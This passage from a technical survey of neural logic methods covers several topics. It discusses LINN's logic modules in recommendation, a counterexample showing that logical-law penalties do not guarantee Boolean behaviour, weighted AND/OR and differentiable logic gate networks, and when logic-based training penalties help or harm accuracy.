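| not (e₁ and e₂ and …), or x | 0.4224 | 0.4521 | 0.3626 |
| not x, or (e₁ and e₂ and …) | 0.4144 | 0.4506 | 0.3541 |

On both Amazon data sets, the equivalent wording did significantly worse than the original. On Electronics, the change of wording lowered the score by 0.0252, although it should have made no difference. Reversing the rule lowered the score by only another 0.0085.

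Chen and colleagues attribute the first gap to the number of modules. The standard wording uses only NOT and OR, while the equivalent wording also requires training AND, which is harder when data are sparse. In support of this explanation, the two wordings performed about equally well on ML-100k, where the data are much denser. But each wording had its own trained network, so the test can't separate the effect of ease of training from that of meaning. Giving both wordings to one trained network and comparing the output vectors would test De Morgan's law more directly.

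Chen and colleagues take the weak results of the converse rule as evidence that a sensible logical structure matters. It is more surprising that the rule worked at all. Every event in the history happened, so "e₁ and e₂ and …" is true, and "not x, or true" is true for every x. All 101 candidates therefore tie under ordinary logic. Random ordering would give an nDCG@10 of about 0.045, but the converse system scored between 0.35 and 0.45, close to the best rival without logic modules. Its rankings must come from information in the vectors other than their truth values.

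In the second test, Chen and colleagues tried to remove that information by adding a loss that pulled each event's vector towards T if the customer liked the item and towards F if not. They tested four weights for this loss, from 0.001 to 1. On ML-100k, nDCG@10 dropped sharply as the weight rose, and the results on the other data sets were similar.

This drop is expected under ordinary logic, because the history cannot affect the ranking once every event is either true or false. The ranking then depends only on the program's estimate of whether this customer likes this item.

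### What the ten laws leave open

The modules could satisfy all ten regularisers perfectly and still not be Boolean. One counterexample uses six vectors: T, F, "raven", "not raven", "black" and "not black". T is (1, 0, 0), "raven" is (0, 1, 0), "black" is (0, 0, 1), and NOT reverses a vector's direction. AND and OR follow the usual laws when one input is T or F, or when the two inputs are the same statement or opposites. For every other pair, such as "raven" and "black", AND returns F and OR returns T.

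This system obeys all ten laws, and all ten penalties are at their minimum. AND and OR are also commutative and associative, so shuffling the inputs would reveal no fault. De Morgan's laws hold as well. But distributivity fails:

raven and (black or not black) = raven and T = raven

(raven and black) or (raven and not black) = F or F = F

In this system, no raven is black and no raven is any other colour, yet ravens exist. Mathematicians know this six-element structure as MO2.

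The truth table for AND on these six vectors has 36 entries. The ten laws, with commutativity, determine 28 of them. The other eight combine a raven statement with a colour statement, and these are the entries most needed for reasoning. A distributivity regulariser would rule out this example, since identity, complementation, commutativity and distributivity together are enough to define Boolean logic. Shi and colleagues instead write every expression as an OR of ANDs. This avoids the need to make the two sides of the distributive law agree, but it does not correct the value of "raven and black".

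The remaining entries have to be learned from the labels. In the equations, training on the labels can do this by moving each variable close to T or F, where the laws are sufficient. In recommendation, the AND module seems to learn something else. Shi and colleagues picked nine films and computed LINN's truth degree for "film i and film j" for every pair. The scores were nearly the same in either order, so the module had learned to be roughly commutative. Pairs of popular films scored highest, and an unpopular drama scored well with a popular musical that the researchers consider similar.

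LINN gives a film the same vector for every customer, so its score for "film i and film j" behaves more like an estimate of how often people like both films than the truth value of a statement about any one person. The score is useful for recommending films, but it measures association rather than logical conjunction.

### Does NOT learn negation?

Shi and colleagues tested the NOT module by removing disliked items from the histories. LINN's nDCG@10 fell from 0.4064 to 0.3990 on ML-100k and from 0.4191 to 0.4172 on Electronics, so the module was using some information from dislikes.

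They also tried three ways of adding the dislikes to three rival recommenders. Reversing the vector of a disliked item made all three worse on both data sets. So did passing the vector through a small network built like the NOT module but trained without the logical laws, which lowered the score of NARM, the strongest rival, from 0.4022 to 0.3842 on ML-100k. The third method, which gave each item a second, separately learned vector for "disliked", slightly improved nDCG@10 for one of the three.

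The failure of simple reversal raises doubts about the regularisers, because the negation penalty is smallest when NOT reverses a vector. Disliking a film may not be the opposite of liking it in every respect, since someone who dislikes a horror film still chose to watch horror. The results suggest that a regularised NOT can handle dislikes better than an unconstrained network. But they don't show how much the regularisers contribute, because LINN differs from its rivals in many other ways.

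### Later uses of the modules

Researchers, including some of the original authors, have since reused the modules and their laws, mostly in larger systems where the regularisers' contribution is hard to see. *Neural Logic Analogy Learning* (Fan and Zhang, 2022) applied them to letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does IJK become?" Its system, Noan, represents each letter as a vector and turns "ABC becomes ABD" into "if A and B and C, then A and B and D". It trains on simple facts about the alphabet and on the example in the puzzle, then ranks 20 candidate answers by truth degree. On 20 difficult puzzles, its first choice matched the most popular human answer 18 times, compared with 11 for Pisa and 6 for Metacat, two earlier programs.

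Fan and Zhang report no run without the regularisers. Noan's success is also surprising if its modules are logical operators. In one puzzle, ABAC becomes ACAB, and the solver has to change DEFG in the same way. Most people answered DGFE and some answered FGDE, and Noan ranked these answers first and second. But "D and E and F and G" means the same in any order, so "if DEFG, then DGFE", "if DEFG, then FGDE" and the rules for all other rearrangements are tautologies. Real logical operators would give them all the same score. Any genuine preference for DGFE has to come from an AND module that is sensitive to order, which violates commutativity. Idempotence would cause a similar problem in puzzles with repeated letters, because it makes AAA equivalent to A.

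*Learn Basic Skills and Reuse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a program to search for the best logical expression for each customer, instead of joining the items in every history with AND. A history of five items allows 737,280 arrangements of the modules. The expressions found by the search outperformed fixed ones, which is evidence that the choice of expression matters but doesn't show whether the regularisers help.

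*HAKE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses NOT and OR modules to recognise human activities in pictures, and its training objectives include logical laws. Many of its rules came from people, such as the rule that if a head is reading something, a hand is holding something and there is a newspaper, then the person is reading a newspaper. The system has 4,090 rules for 156 activities and relies on more than 26 million labels for body parts and objects, so we can tell little from its overall accuracy about whether the laws help.

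The largest reported gains come from DMWM, the 2025 world model that uses LINN's modules to check its predictions. Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. When DMWM planned more than 30 steps ahead in complex tasks, it earned on average 120% more reward than two systems based on Dreamer, a well-known world model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regularisers, because DMWM also adds a second network, new versions of AND and OR and a feedback loop, and the paper has no run that removes only the regularisers.

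Wang and colleagues also report a score for "logical consistency", on which DMWM beat Dreamer by 14.3%. Two other world models without logic modules came within about 3% of DMWM, so most of the improvement over Dreamer is possible without logic. The score is also close to what DMWM is trained to improve, which gives DMWM an advantage over the other models.

A deeper problem is that the modules in DMWM learn only from transitions that happened, so every training example is a true implication. *Dual-Mind World Models* trains its modules the same way. In DMWM, a trainable network converts each state into a logic vector. If it gave every state a vector close to T, every rule of the form "if this state and this action, then that next state" would count as true, including rules that predict impossible states. The regularisers would not prevent this, because T obeys all the laws. The equations and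 the recommenders have some protection because their training includes false expressions or randomly chosen items that should score lower.

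## Can an operator keep a logical form and still have trainable parts?

A designer can fix the formulas for AND, OR and NOT but include trainable numbers in them. These numbers might determine which inputs an AND uses, or whether a unit computes AND or OR. Unlike a free operator module, such a unit can only become a logical operation or a blend of several. Rounding the numbers after training can leave a single operation, so that people can read the result as a formula.

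### Weighted AND and OR

Suppose an AND has several candidate inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a trainable weight between 0 and 1. The weighted AND is

AND = product, over all inputs, of 1 − wᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

With weights of 1 and 0.1 and inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives

(1 − 1 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828.

An input with weight 1 counts in full, and an input with weight 0 has no effect because its factor is always 1. Here the second input is mostly false, but because its weight is small, it lowers the result only from 0.9 to 0.828. If both weights were 1, the formula would be the ordinary product t-norm and give 0.18.

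The matching OR is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − wᵢxᵢ). For the same weights and inputs, it gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.902.

*Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) interprets each weight w as the probability that the input x belongs in the formula. If the input belongs, its factor is x, and if it doesn't, its factor is 1. The probability-weighted average of the two is wx + (1 − w), which equals 1 − w(1 − x). A weight of 0.1 therefore means that the input is probably irrelevant.

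Payani and Fekri had used the same formulas in 2019 because they wanted a weight of 1 to include an input and a weight of 0 to leave it out. They also called their system a Neural Logic Network, but it has little in common with the free modules that Shi and colleagues published under that name the same year.

These formulas contain no NOT. Earlier systems gave the network a second, negated copy of every input, which doubled the number of weights. Perreault and colleagues instead let weights range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight makes the AND use the input's negation. In their example, an AND has weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". A green ball that is not heavy scores 1 × 0.35 × 0.85 ≈ 0.30, which is hard to interpret. Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 turns the AND into "a ball that is not green", and the same ball scores 0.

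*Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) uses −1 for false and 1 for true. A trainable gate multiplies each input by 1 to keep it or by −1 to negate it. A separate trainable sign makes each unit an AND or an OR.

### Rules that people can read

Perreault and colleagues use one layer of weighted ANDs, each representing a rule, and join the rules with a weighted OR. After training, a program goes through the weights one at a time and keeps whichever rounded value gives the lower loss. It then removes every weight the network doesn't need.

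They compared this network with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which uses similar ANDs and ORs but ends with a weighted sum of the rules. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100) and the average number of rules.

| Data set | AND/OR network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 | 100 | 313.6 |
| Chess endgames | 99.3 | 9.2 | 99.5 | 461.8 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 6.8 | 98.9 | 35.0 |
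| MONK's second problem | 79.2 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 101.0 |

The tic-tac-toe task was to predict from a finished board whether X had won, and the AND/OR network found exactly the eight winning lines. On MONK's second problem, an artificial task with 15 known rules, it recovered just over half of them. RRL recovered none but predicted far better, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has found the true rules. The AND/OR network also predicted worse than RRL on three other data sets, by 15 to 25 points.

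Readable rules can still differ from the ones people have in mind. In one preliminary run, the network replaced the two diagonal lines with the rule that X wins if a diagonal contains no O. This rule would be wrong on an unfinished board, but it is correct for finished games. Any line of three Os crosses both diagonals, so if a diagonal has no O, O can't have won. The game can't be a draw either, because the board would be full and the diagonal would be three Xs.

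People can also spot a suspicious rule more easily when they can read it. Perreault and colleagues merged five networks trained on kidney disease data and found four rules that classified all 400 patients correctly. One of them was "if the patient has diabetes, the patient has chronic kidney disease", which is true in this data set but not in general.

### Keeping the operator logical during training

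A weighted AND with a fractional weight can break the rule that one false input makes an AND false. With weights of 1 and 0.1, inputs of 1 and 0.2 give an output of 0.92.

IBM's Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevent this by restricting the weights. For two inputs, their AND is

β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂),

with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. When β and both weights are 1, this is the Łukasiewicz AND. The designer chooses a threshold α above 0.5, and truth degrees of at least α count as true and those of at most 1 − α as false. Training can use only values of β and the weights for which true inputs give a true result and any false input gives a false one.

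With α = 0.8 and equal weights, the smallest permitted weight is 1.5, with β = 1.4. Two inputs of 0.8 then give 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8, the lowest value that counts as true. Inputs of 1 and 0.2 give 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, the highest value that counts as false. The restriction also rules out a weight of 0, which would make the AND ignore a false input. Training therefore can't drop an irrelevant condition unless the designer loosens the restriction.

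Logical Neural Networks also start with more structure. According to Perreault and colleagues, these networks encode a template for a rule about relations, and training searches for the best rule of that form.

### Units that slide from one operator to another

A single number can also determine which operator a unit computes. Godfrey and Gashler (2017), in *A parameterized activation function for learning fuzzy logic operations*, use −1 for false, 1 for true and the formula

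(x + α)(y + α) / (|α| + 1) − |α|.

When α is 1, the operator is AND. When α is 0, it is xy, which is true if the inputs match (XNOR). When α is −1, it is NOR, which is true only if both inputs are false. Negating the output gives NAND, XOR and OR, respectively.

For α from 0 to 1, changing α affects only the truth-table row with two false inputs. That row gives 1 under XNOR, −0.33 when α is 0.5 and −1 under AND. Mixed inputs always give −1 and two true inputs always give 1. An example with two true inputs therefore can't help decide between XNOR and AND, and the slope with respect to α is correctly zero. Godfrey and Gashler rejected a smoother formula, with α² in place of |α|, because it would push α towards one of the two operators without evidence.

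Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, slide an ordinary neuron towards AND or OR by adjusting its bias, the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted inputs:

output = tanh(sum of wᵢxᵢ + δ × (largest |wᵢ| − sum of |wᵢ|)).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The unit becomes an AND as δ rises to 1 and an OR as δ falls to −1, and a negative weight negates its input. For example, with two weights of 6 and δ = 1, the constant is −6. Two true inputs then give tanh(6), which is almost 1, while one true and one false input give tanh(−6), which is almost −1.

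Unequal weights weaken the AND. If the weights are 6 and 1, the constant is −1. When the first input is true and the second is false, the output is tanh(6 − 1 − 1) = tanh(4), which is still almost fully true. In general, an input can't make the AND false on its own if its weight is less than half the largest weight. Cingillioglu and Russo therefore set every remaining weight to 6 or −6 after training.

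### Networks of logic gates

A network can also choose from all 16 possible operators, or gates, on two true-or-false inputs. These are four versions of AND and four of OR (with various negations), XOR and XNOR, four that output one input or its negation, and two that always give the same output.

*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) gives each unit two inputs, chosen at random and then fixed, and 16 trainable scores, one for each possible two-input gate. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the unit computes all 16 gates with the product operators and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, a unit with probabilities of 0.7 for AND and 0.3 for OR gives 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 ≈ 0.40. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate, which takes 4 bits to store.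 Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network classifies an image by picking the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, adapted the method to images by applying the same small tree of gates at every position. The table compares these systems with a conventional network and FINN, a network whose weights are all −1 or 1. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

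| Data | System | Accuracy (%) | Size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Conventional | 98.40 | 22.6 million parameters | 2.2 ms (processor) |
| MNIST | Logic gates, 2022 | 98.47 | 384,000 gates | 7 µs (processor) |
| MNIST | Logic gates, 2024 | 99.23 | 566,000 gates | 5 ns (FPGA) |
| CIFAR-10 | Logic gates, 2022 | 62.14 | 5.12 million gates | about 73 µs (processor) |
| CIFAR-10 | FINN | 80.10 | 901 million gates | 45.6 µs (FPGA) |
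| CIFAR-10 | Logic gates, 2024 | 80.17 | 16 million gates | 24 ns (FPGA) |

On MNIST, the first logic gate network was about 300 times faster than the conventional network on the same kind of processor, and needed 188 kilobytes of storage instead of 86 megabytes. The largest version from 2024 reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates. The most accurate other model in the comparison reached 91%, but needed 87 billion gates.

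Training a network is much slower than running it, because during training every unit has to compute all 16 gates. One network of 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on a graphics processor. Researchers have since extended the method to sequences, regression and time series, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) makes the connections trainable as well as the gates.

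### The gap between the soft and the rounded network

The discretisation gap is the change in accuracy caused by rounding. In the 2022 MNIST experiments, the gap was under 0.1 percentage points because most units had already converged to one gate. Godfrey and Gashler found much larger gaps when they rounded their sliding units to pure operators. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Data set | Conventional network | Sliding units | After rounding |
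|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 29.7 | 22.8 | 35.1 |
| Vehicle | 18.0 | 28.7 | 67.8 |
| Waveform | 15.0 | 15.3 | 68.4 |
| Yeast | 46.1 | 49.8 | 82.9 |

On the three-class waveform data, the soft network was nearly as accurate as the conventional one, but the rounded network did no better than guessing. The soft network must have relied on values between the pure operators. A soft network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that it has learned a logical formula.

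The gap also depends on the inputs. When Cingillioglu and Russo gave their units true-or-false facts about graphs, rounding lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, from 100% to 99%. When another network had to extract the facts from pictures, rounding lowered accuracy on a mixture of tasks from 98% to 51% with 100 training examples, and from 99% to 92% with 5,000. On noisy graph data, rounding sometimes raised accuracy. In one setting, accuracy rose from 89% to 99%, probably because rounding removed weights that had fitted the noise.

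In logic gate networks, the accuracy gap between the trained network and its rounded version grows with depth. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that rounding could lower accuracy by about 3 points. Almost half of the units, mostly in the early layers, were still about as far from settling on a single gate as before training, so rounding assigned them gates that training had not really selected.

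Even a trained unit can end up with the wrong gate. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give the example of a unit with probabilities of 0.4 for "pass on A", 0.3 for "pass on B" and 0.3 for "A or B":

| A | B | Soft output | Most probable gate (A) | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
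| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft output is closest to OR, but the usual method keeps "pass on A". Rüttgers and colleagues replace the 16 scores with four numbers, one for each row of the truth table, and round each to 0 or 1, which always gives the gate closest to the soft unit.

The closest gate for each unit isn't always the best for the whole network, because its effect depends on the gates that follow. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) shows that choosing gates one by one can give a worse result than necessary, even when the soft network is optimal. A high probability for the chosen gate doesn't generally guarantee that it is the best choice either.

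Another remedy is to use hard choices during training. Yousefi and colleagues add random noise to each unit's 16 scores and compute the output using only the gate that then scores highest. To compute slopes, they use the soft average instead, a substitution known as a straight-through estimator. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no undecided units, and the networks reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster. In tests, the noise alone reduced the gap, and adding the straight-through step reduced it further but slowed training slightly.

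### Why deep stacks are hard to train

Like the product t-norm, the weighted AND can have tiny slopes even in a single layer. If 50 irrelevant inputs are false and each has a weight of 0.5, the AND is at most 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. When the weights and inputs are all 0 or 1, an AND with two false inputs has zero slope with respect to either, because changing only one of them to true leaves the result at 0.

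Perreault and colleagues limit the main part of their network to two layers, both for this reason and because deeper rules are harder to interpret. After each pass through the data, they also give new random weights to rules that have stopped learning. Wei and Zhu replace the product with the minimum, which usually corrects only one input. But their values are all −1 or 1, so false inputs tie for the minimum, and the program divides the slope equally among them.

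Logic gate networks have a different problem. Every gate has a negation among the 16, and the two have opposite slopes. For example, "pass on A" has a slope of 1 for A, and "pass on the negation of A" has a slope of −1. An untrained unit gives the two gates similar probabilities, so their slopes mostly cancel. Petersen and colleagues found that each untrained gate reduced the gradient to 10–20% of its previous size, which leaves at most about 0.006% after six layers. Rüttgers and colleagues measured a gradient of about 10⁻³⁴ in a 40-layer network.

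The 2024 networks avoid most of this loss by starting every gate with a probability of about 90% for "pass on A". The slope for A is then about 0.9, so 15 gates in a row keep about a fifth of the gradient. Training replaces the pass-through wherever another gate works better. Without this starting point, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 76.2%. The four-number version of a gate also needs this starting point, because with an ordinary random start its gradient still shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶ over 40 layers.

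### What the logical form gives up

A weighted AND fixes the value of "a and b" for any two statements, whereas the ten penalties on free modules don't determine it for unrelated statements. The order of its inputs doesn't matter, and once its weights are 0 or 1, it gives the correct output for every combination of true and false inputs. With signed weights, De Morgan's laws also hold exactly, even before rounding. Idempotence doesn't hold, because the soft version uses the product.

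A network built from logical operators isn't necessarily readable. After rounding, each gate in a logic gate network is an exact logical operator, but nobody can read a formula with 61 million of them. Readability depends on using inputs that people understand and keeping the number of rules small.

The restriction also makes some simple patterns hard to learn. One of Perreault and colleagues' data sets describes a balance scale, which tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger. An AND/OR network can represent this rule only by listing all 625 cases. Its F1 score was between 54 and 58, depending on how the inputs were encoded, while RRL, which uses a weighted sum, scored between 74 and 79. Free modules are more flexible still, because their vectors can carry information such as which products go together. A weighted AND would lose this information because it receives only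 truth degrees.

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) keeps a different part of the logic fixed. It computes "for all" as a minimum and "there exists" as a maximum, and applies the same small network to every combination of objects. That network can learn any mixture of AND, OR and NOT. After training on small problems, such as sorting short lists, the system solved larger ones perfectly in several tasks. It could therefore apply what it had learned to new objects, even though nothing guaranteed that its connectives were logical.

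## When do logic penalties improve a trained network?

A logic penalty changes only the training loss, so researchers can measure its effect by training the same network with and without the rules. The gain in accuracy has ranged from zero to about 20 points. The gain depends largely on whether the rules add information that the labels lack, and on how well the network could already use its data.

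### The same network with and without rules

In the text-chunking experiment by Medina Grespan and colleagues, rules against impossible tag sequences raised the F1 score from 79.46 to 80.14 with 10% of the labels, and from 89.18 to 89.75 with all of them (using the product operators and the Goguen implication). Adding the other 90% of the labels without any rules raised the score by 9.72 points, about 14 times as much as the rules did with 10% of the labels.

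The small gain is unsurprising because the program applied the rules to the same labelled sentences, and the correct tags for those sentences already obey the rules. So the penalty could only change how strongly training corrected different mistakes.

Medina Grespan and colleagues conclude that rules help more when labels are scarce. This was true for three of their four sets of operators, but with the Łukasiewicz operators the gain from rules was slightly larger with all the labels (0.34 points) than with a tenth of them (0.30).

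Rules can improve accuracy more when they also cover unlabelled data. In the MNIST test with labels for 1% of the images, rules about pairs of images showing the same digit raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.3%, and rules about pairs whose digits add up to 9 raised it to 97.7%. Using both sets of rules raised it to 98.0%, cutting the original error rate by more than half.

Some of those rules worked only in combination. One kind was that two zeros are the same digit, and another was that an image showing the same digit as a zero is also a zero. The first kind alone gave 95.6% and the second alone gave 95.2%, but together they gave 97.1%. The first mainly helps the network predict whether two digits are the same, and the second can then use those predictions to correct how the network classifies each digit.

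However, the baseline was weak. Ladder networks had already reached 98.9% without rules, using only 100 labels, about a sixth as many. Training with the rules also took 1 hour 52 minutes, compared with 35 minutes on labels alone.

Ahmed and colleagues tested rules on a harder problem with few labels. Their network found entities in text, such as people and organisations, and named the relations between them. The rules stated which types of entity each relation can connect. The ACE05 data come from several kinds of text, and the SciERC data from scientific papers. The table shows F1 scores, which count a relation as correct only if its entities are also correct. In "self-training", the network and the rules are used to label the remaining text, and the network then trains on those labels.

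| Data | Labels per relation | Labels only | Self-training | Product penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | 3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| ACE05 | 15 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 27.4 |
| ACE05 | 75 | 33.0 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| SciERC | 3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| SciERC | 15 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| SciERC | 75 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 23.7 |

Both penalties beat training on labels alone in every row, but the gain did not shrink steadily as labels were added. Semantic loss helped most with 15 labels per relation on ACE05 and with 75 on SciERC. This is probably because a network trained with almost no labels identifies too few entities and relations correctly for rules about which ones fit together to help much.

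### Using the rule to make labels

In the digit-arithmetic experiment by Medina Grespan and colleagues, training with a joint logic loss did slightly worse than training the digit network separately and using its answers to label the image pairs. The table gives percentages for both methods with the product operators and 5,000 pairs. The joint runs used the Goguen implication.

| Labelled digits | Digits right: joint | Digits right: separate | Arithmetic right: joint | Arithmetic right: separate | Rule satisfied: joint | Rule satisfied: separate |
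|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 88.0 | 89.7 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| 5,000 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| 25,000 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 92.8 |

Separate training gave better arithmetic at every size. The separately trained networks also satisfied the rule more often, even though their loss included no rule.

The digit columns also compare training with and without the rules, because the separate digit network learned from labels alone. Adding the rules through the joint loss barely changed digit accuracy with 5,000 or 25,000 labels. With 1,000 labels it lowered accuracy slightly, from 96.7% to 95.1% with the Reichenbach implication, probably because the joint loss also adjusts the digit network when the untrained arithmetic networks are wrong. The rules were essential for learning arithmetic, since nothing else connected the digits to the sums,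 but the penalty was not the best way to use them.

Separate training works here because the digit network is already accurate. With 98.4% of digits right, both digits are right in about 97% of pairs, so few of the new labels are wrong. In relation extraction with 75 labels per relation, self-training helped less than the product penalty when the first network was weak. The two methods did about equally well on ACE05, where the first network scored 33. On SciERC, where it scored 12.5, self-training added 1.3 points and the product penalty added 7. Self-training treats the network's uncertain guesses as firm labels, while a penalty keeps that uncertainty during training.

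### Valid answers and correct answers

A penalty can make many more of a network's answers valid without making many more of them correct. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on tasks where every training example had a label. One task was to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the video game Warcraft II, where some kinds of terrain add more weight than others. The other tasks were the grid paths and sushi rankings from the earlier tests of semantic loss. "Entropy" marks the runs that also lowered entropy among the valid answers.

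| Task | Training | Whole answer right (%) | Individual outputs right (%) | Rule satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maps | Labels only | 44.8 | 97.7 | 56.9 |
| Game maps | Semantic loss | 50.9 | 97.7 | 67.4 |
| Game maps | Semantic loss and entropy | 55.0 | 97.9 | 69.8 |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss and entropy | 30.1 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Sushi | Semantic loss | 15.0 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
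| Sushi | Semantic loss and entropy | 18.2 | 71.5 | 96.0 |

On the game maps, semantic loss left the accuracy of individual squares unchanged but raised the share of fully correct paths by 6.1 points. One wrong square can make a whole path incorrect, so more paths can be fully correct if the same number of errors falls on fewer maps.

On the grid, the entropy term raised the share of valid paths by 21.7 points but the share of correct paths by only 1.6. Most of the newly valid paths therefore led from the start to the end by the wrong route. The term may still be worthwhile if a poor but valid path has some use and an invalid one has none, but someone who needs the shortest path benefits only from the 1.6-point gain.

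### How a penalty can help and harm

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, explain the trade-off mathematically. They consider a network that chooses one label for each input, under a rule that forbids some labels. The network's risk, R, is the average probability it gives to wrong labels. Its violation, V, is the average probability it gives to forbidden labels. Training minimises

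R + λV,

and only the first part needs labelled data.

The benefit is a smaller generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on its training examples and on new ones. Suppose some available network never breaks the rule. Its total loss is then equal to its risk, which is at most 1. The network that training selects cannot have a higher total loss, so its λV is at most 1 and its violation V is at most 1/λ. If λ = 10, the selected network's violation is at most 0.1. If λ is 1 or below, this bound rules out no networks, because a violation can never exceed 1.

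A penalty reduces the set of networks that training can choose from, and unlabelled inputs are enough to identify the networks that break the rule. Training is then less likely to choose a network that fits the labelled examples by luck. Wang and colleagues measure the size of the set by its Rademacher complexity, which describes how well its networks can fit random noise.

How much the penalty helps depends on the rule. If most networks that fit the labels already obey the rule, the penalty excludes few of them. Wang and colleagues analyze a simple linear classifier with a rule that always excludes the same label. With ten labels, the rule lowers the upper limit on complexity in their formula by at most about 2.6%.

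The harm is a bias towards networks that obey the rule but are less accurate. Suppose training has two candidates:

| | Risk | Violation | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.14 |
| Network B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.13 |

Training selects network A when λ = 0.5 but network B when λ = 1, even though A is more accurate. This can happen even when the rule is always correct, because B makes fewer errors that violate the rule but more errors of other kinds.

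Wang and colleagues prove that the added risk is at most

λ × (V₀ − V_min),

where V₀ is the violation of the most accurate network available and V_min is the lowest violation that any available network can reach. In the example, the limit is 1 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.03, and the actual increase is 0.02. If the rule is correct and the network is flexible enough to learn every right answer, both violations are 0 and the bias disappears.

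This may explain why, in the path tasks, semantic loss made individual outputs slightly less accurate for the small network on the grid but not for the much larger network on the game maps. The theory covers only tasks with one label per input, though, so it does not strictly apply to paths.

### Enforcing the rule at prediction time

A program can also train a network on labels alone and apply the rule afterwards, by removing forbidden labels from each prediction. Suppose a network gives a picture 0.5 for "raven", 0.3 for "crow" and 0.2 for "swan", and the rule excludes ravens because none live where the camera stood. The program sets "raven" to 0 and rescales "crow" to 0.6 and "swan" to 0.4. If the bird is a crow, the cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.51.

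The improvement of 0.69 equals −ln(0.5), which is the semantic loss of the original prediction. Wang and colleagues show that if a rule is always correct, enforcing it lowers the average cross-entropy by exactly the network's average semantic loss.

A penalty steers training away from networks that break the rule, while enforcement most improves networks that break it often. If the program also enforces a correct rule during training, it in effect minimises cross-entropy minus semantic loss. Enforcement then corrects some of the network's mistakes, so the network's limited capacity can be used elsewhere.

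Enforcing the rules guarantees valid answers, but it does not reduce the complexity of the set of networks, so it lacks the penalty's main theoretical benefit when labels are scarce. It can also be slow when many outputs depend on one another, because the program has to search for the best valid combination.

Designers can combine a logic penalty with enforcement of the rule during training. If enforcement already improves the network, they can add a small penalty and keep at least some of that improvement. But when a correct rule is strictly enforced, no network ever breaks it, so the penalty is the same for every network.

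### Rules that are sometimes wrong

Many useful rules have exceptions. Wang and colleagues prove that enforcing such a rule can lower the cross-entropy if and only if the network's violation (the average probability it gives to labels the rule forbids) is greater than the rule's own error rate. For example, if a rule excludes the correct label for 5% of pictures and the network's violation is 3%, enforcing the rule at any strength makes the predictions worse.

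If the network gives them 10%, mild enforcement helps. For example, the program can halve the weight of every forbidden label before rescaling, which lowers the average cross-entropy by at least

0.10 × 0.5 − 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.015.

Removing the forbidden labels completely would give the correct answer a probability of 0 for 5% of the pictures, so the cross-entropy would be infinite.

A penalty based on the same rule causes harm during training. Suppose the rule forbids the correct label of a labelled picture, and the network can choose any output for that picture. The combined cross-entropy and semantic loss is then lowest when the correct label has probability 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1 and 0.5 for λ = 1. An unlabelled picture of the same kind has no label to counteract the penalty, so the network can correct the mistake only by generalising from labelled exceptions.

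A strong penalty can also prevent enforcement after training from improving the cross-entropy. If the rule is wrong 5% of the time and the network can obey it perfectly, a λ of 20 or more has this effect because it reduces the violation to the rule's error rate or below.

### Consistency in language models

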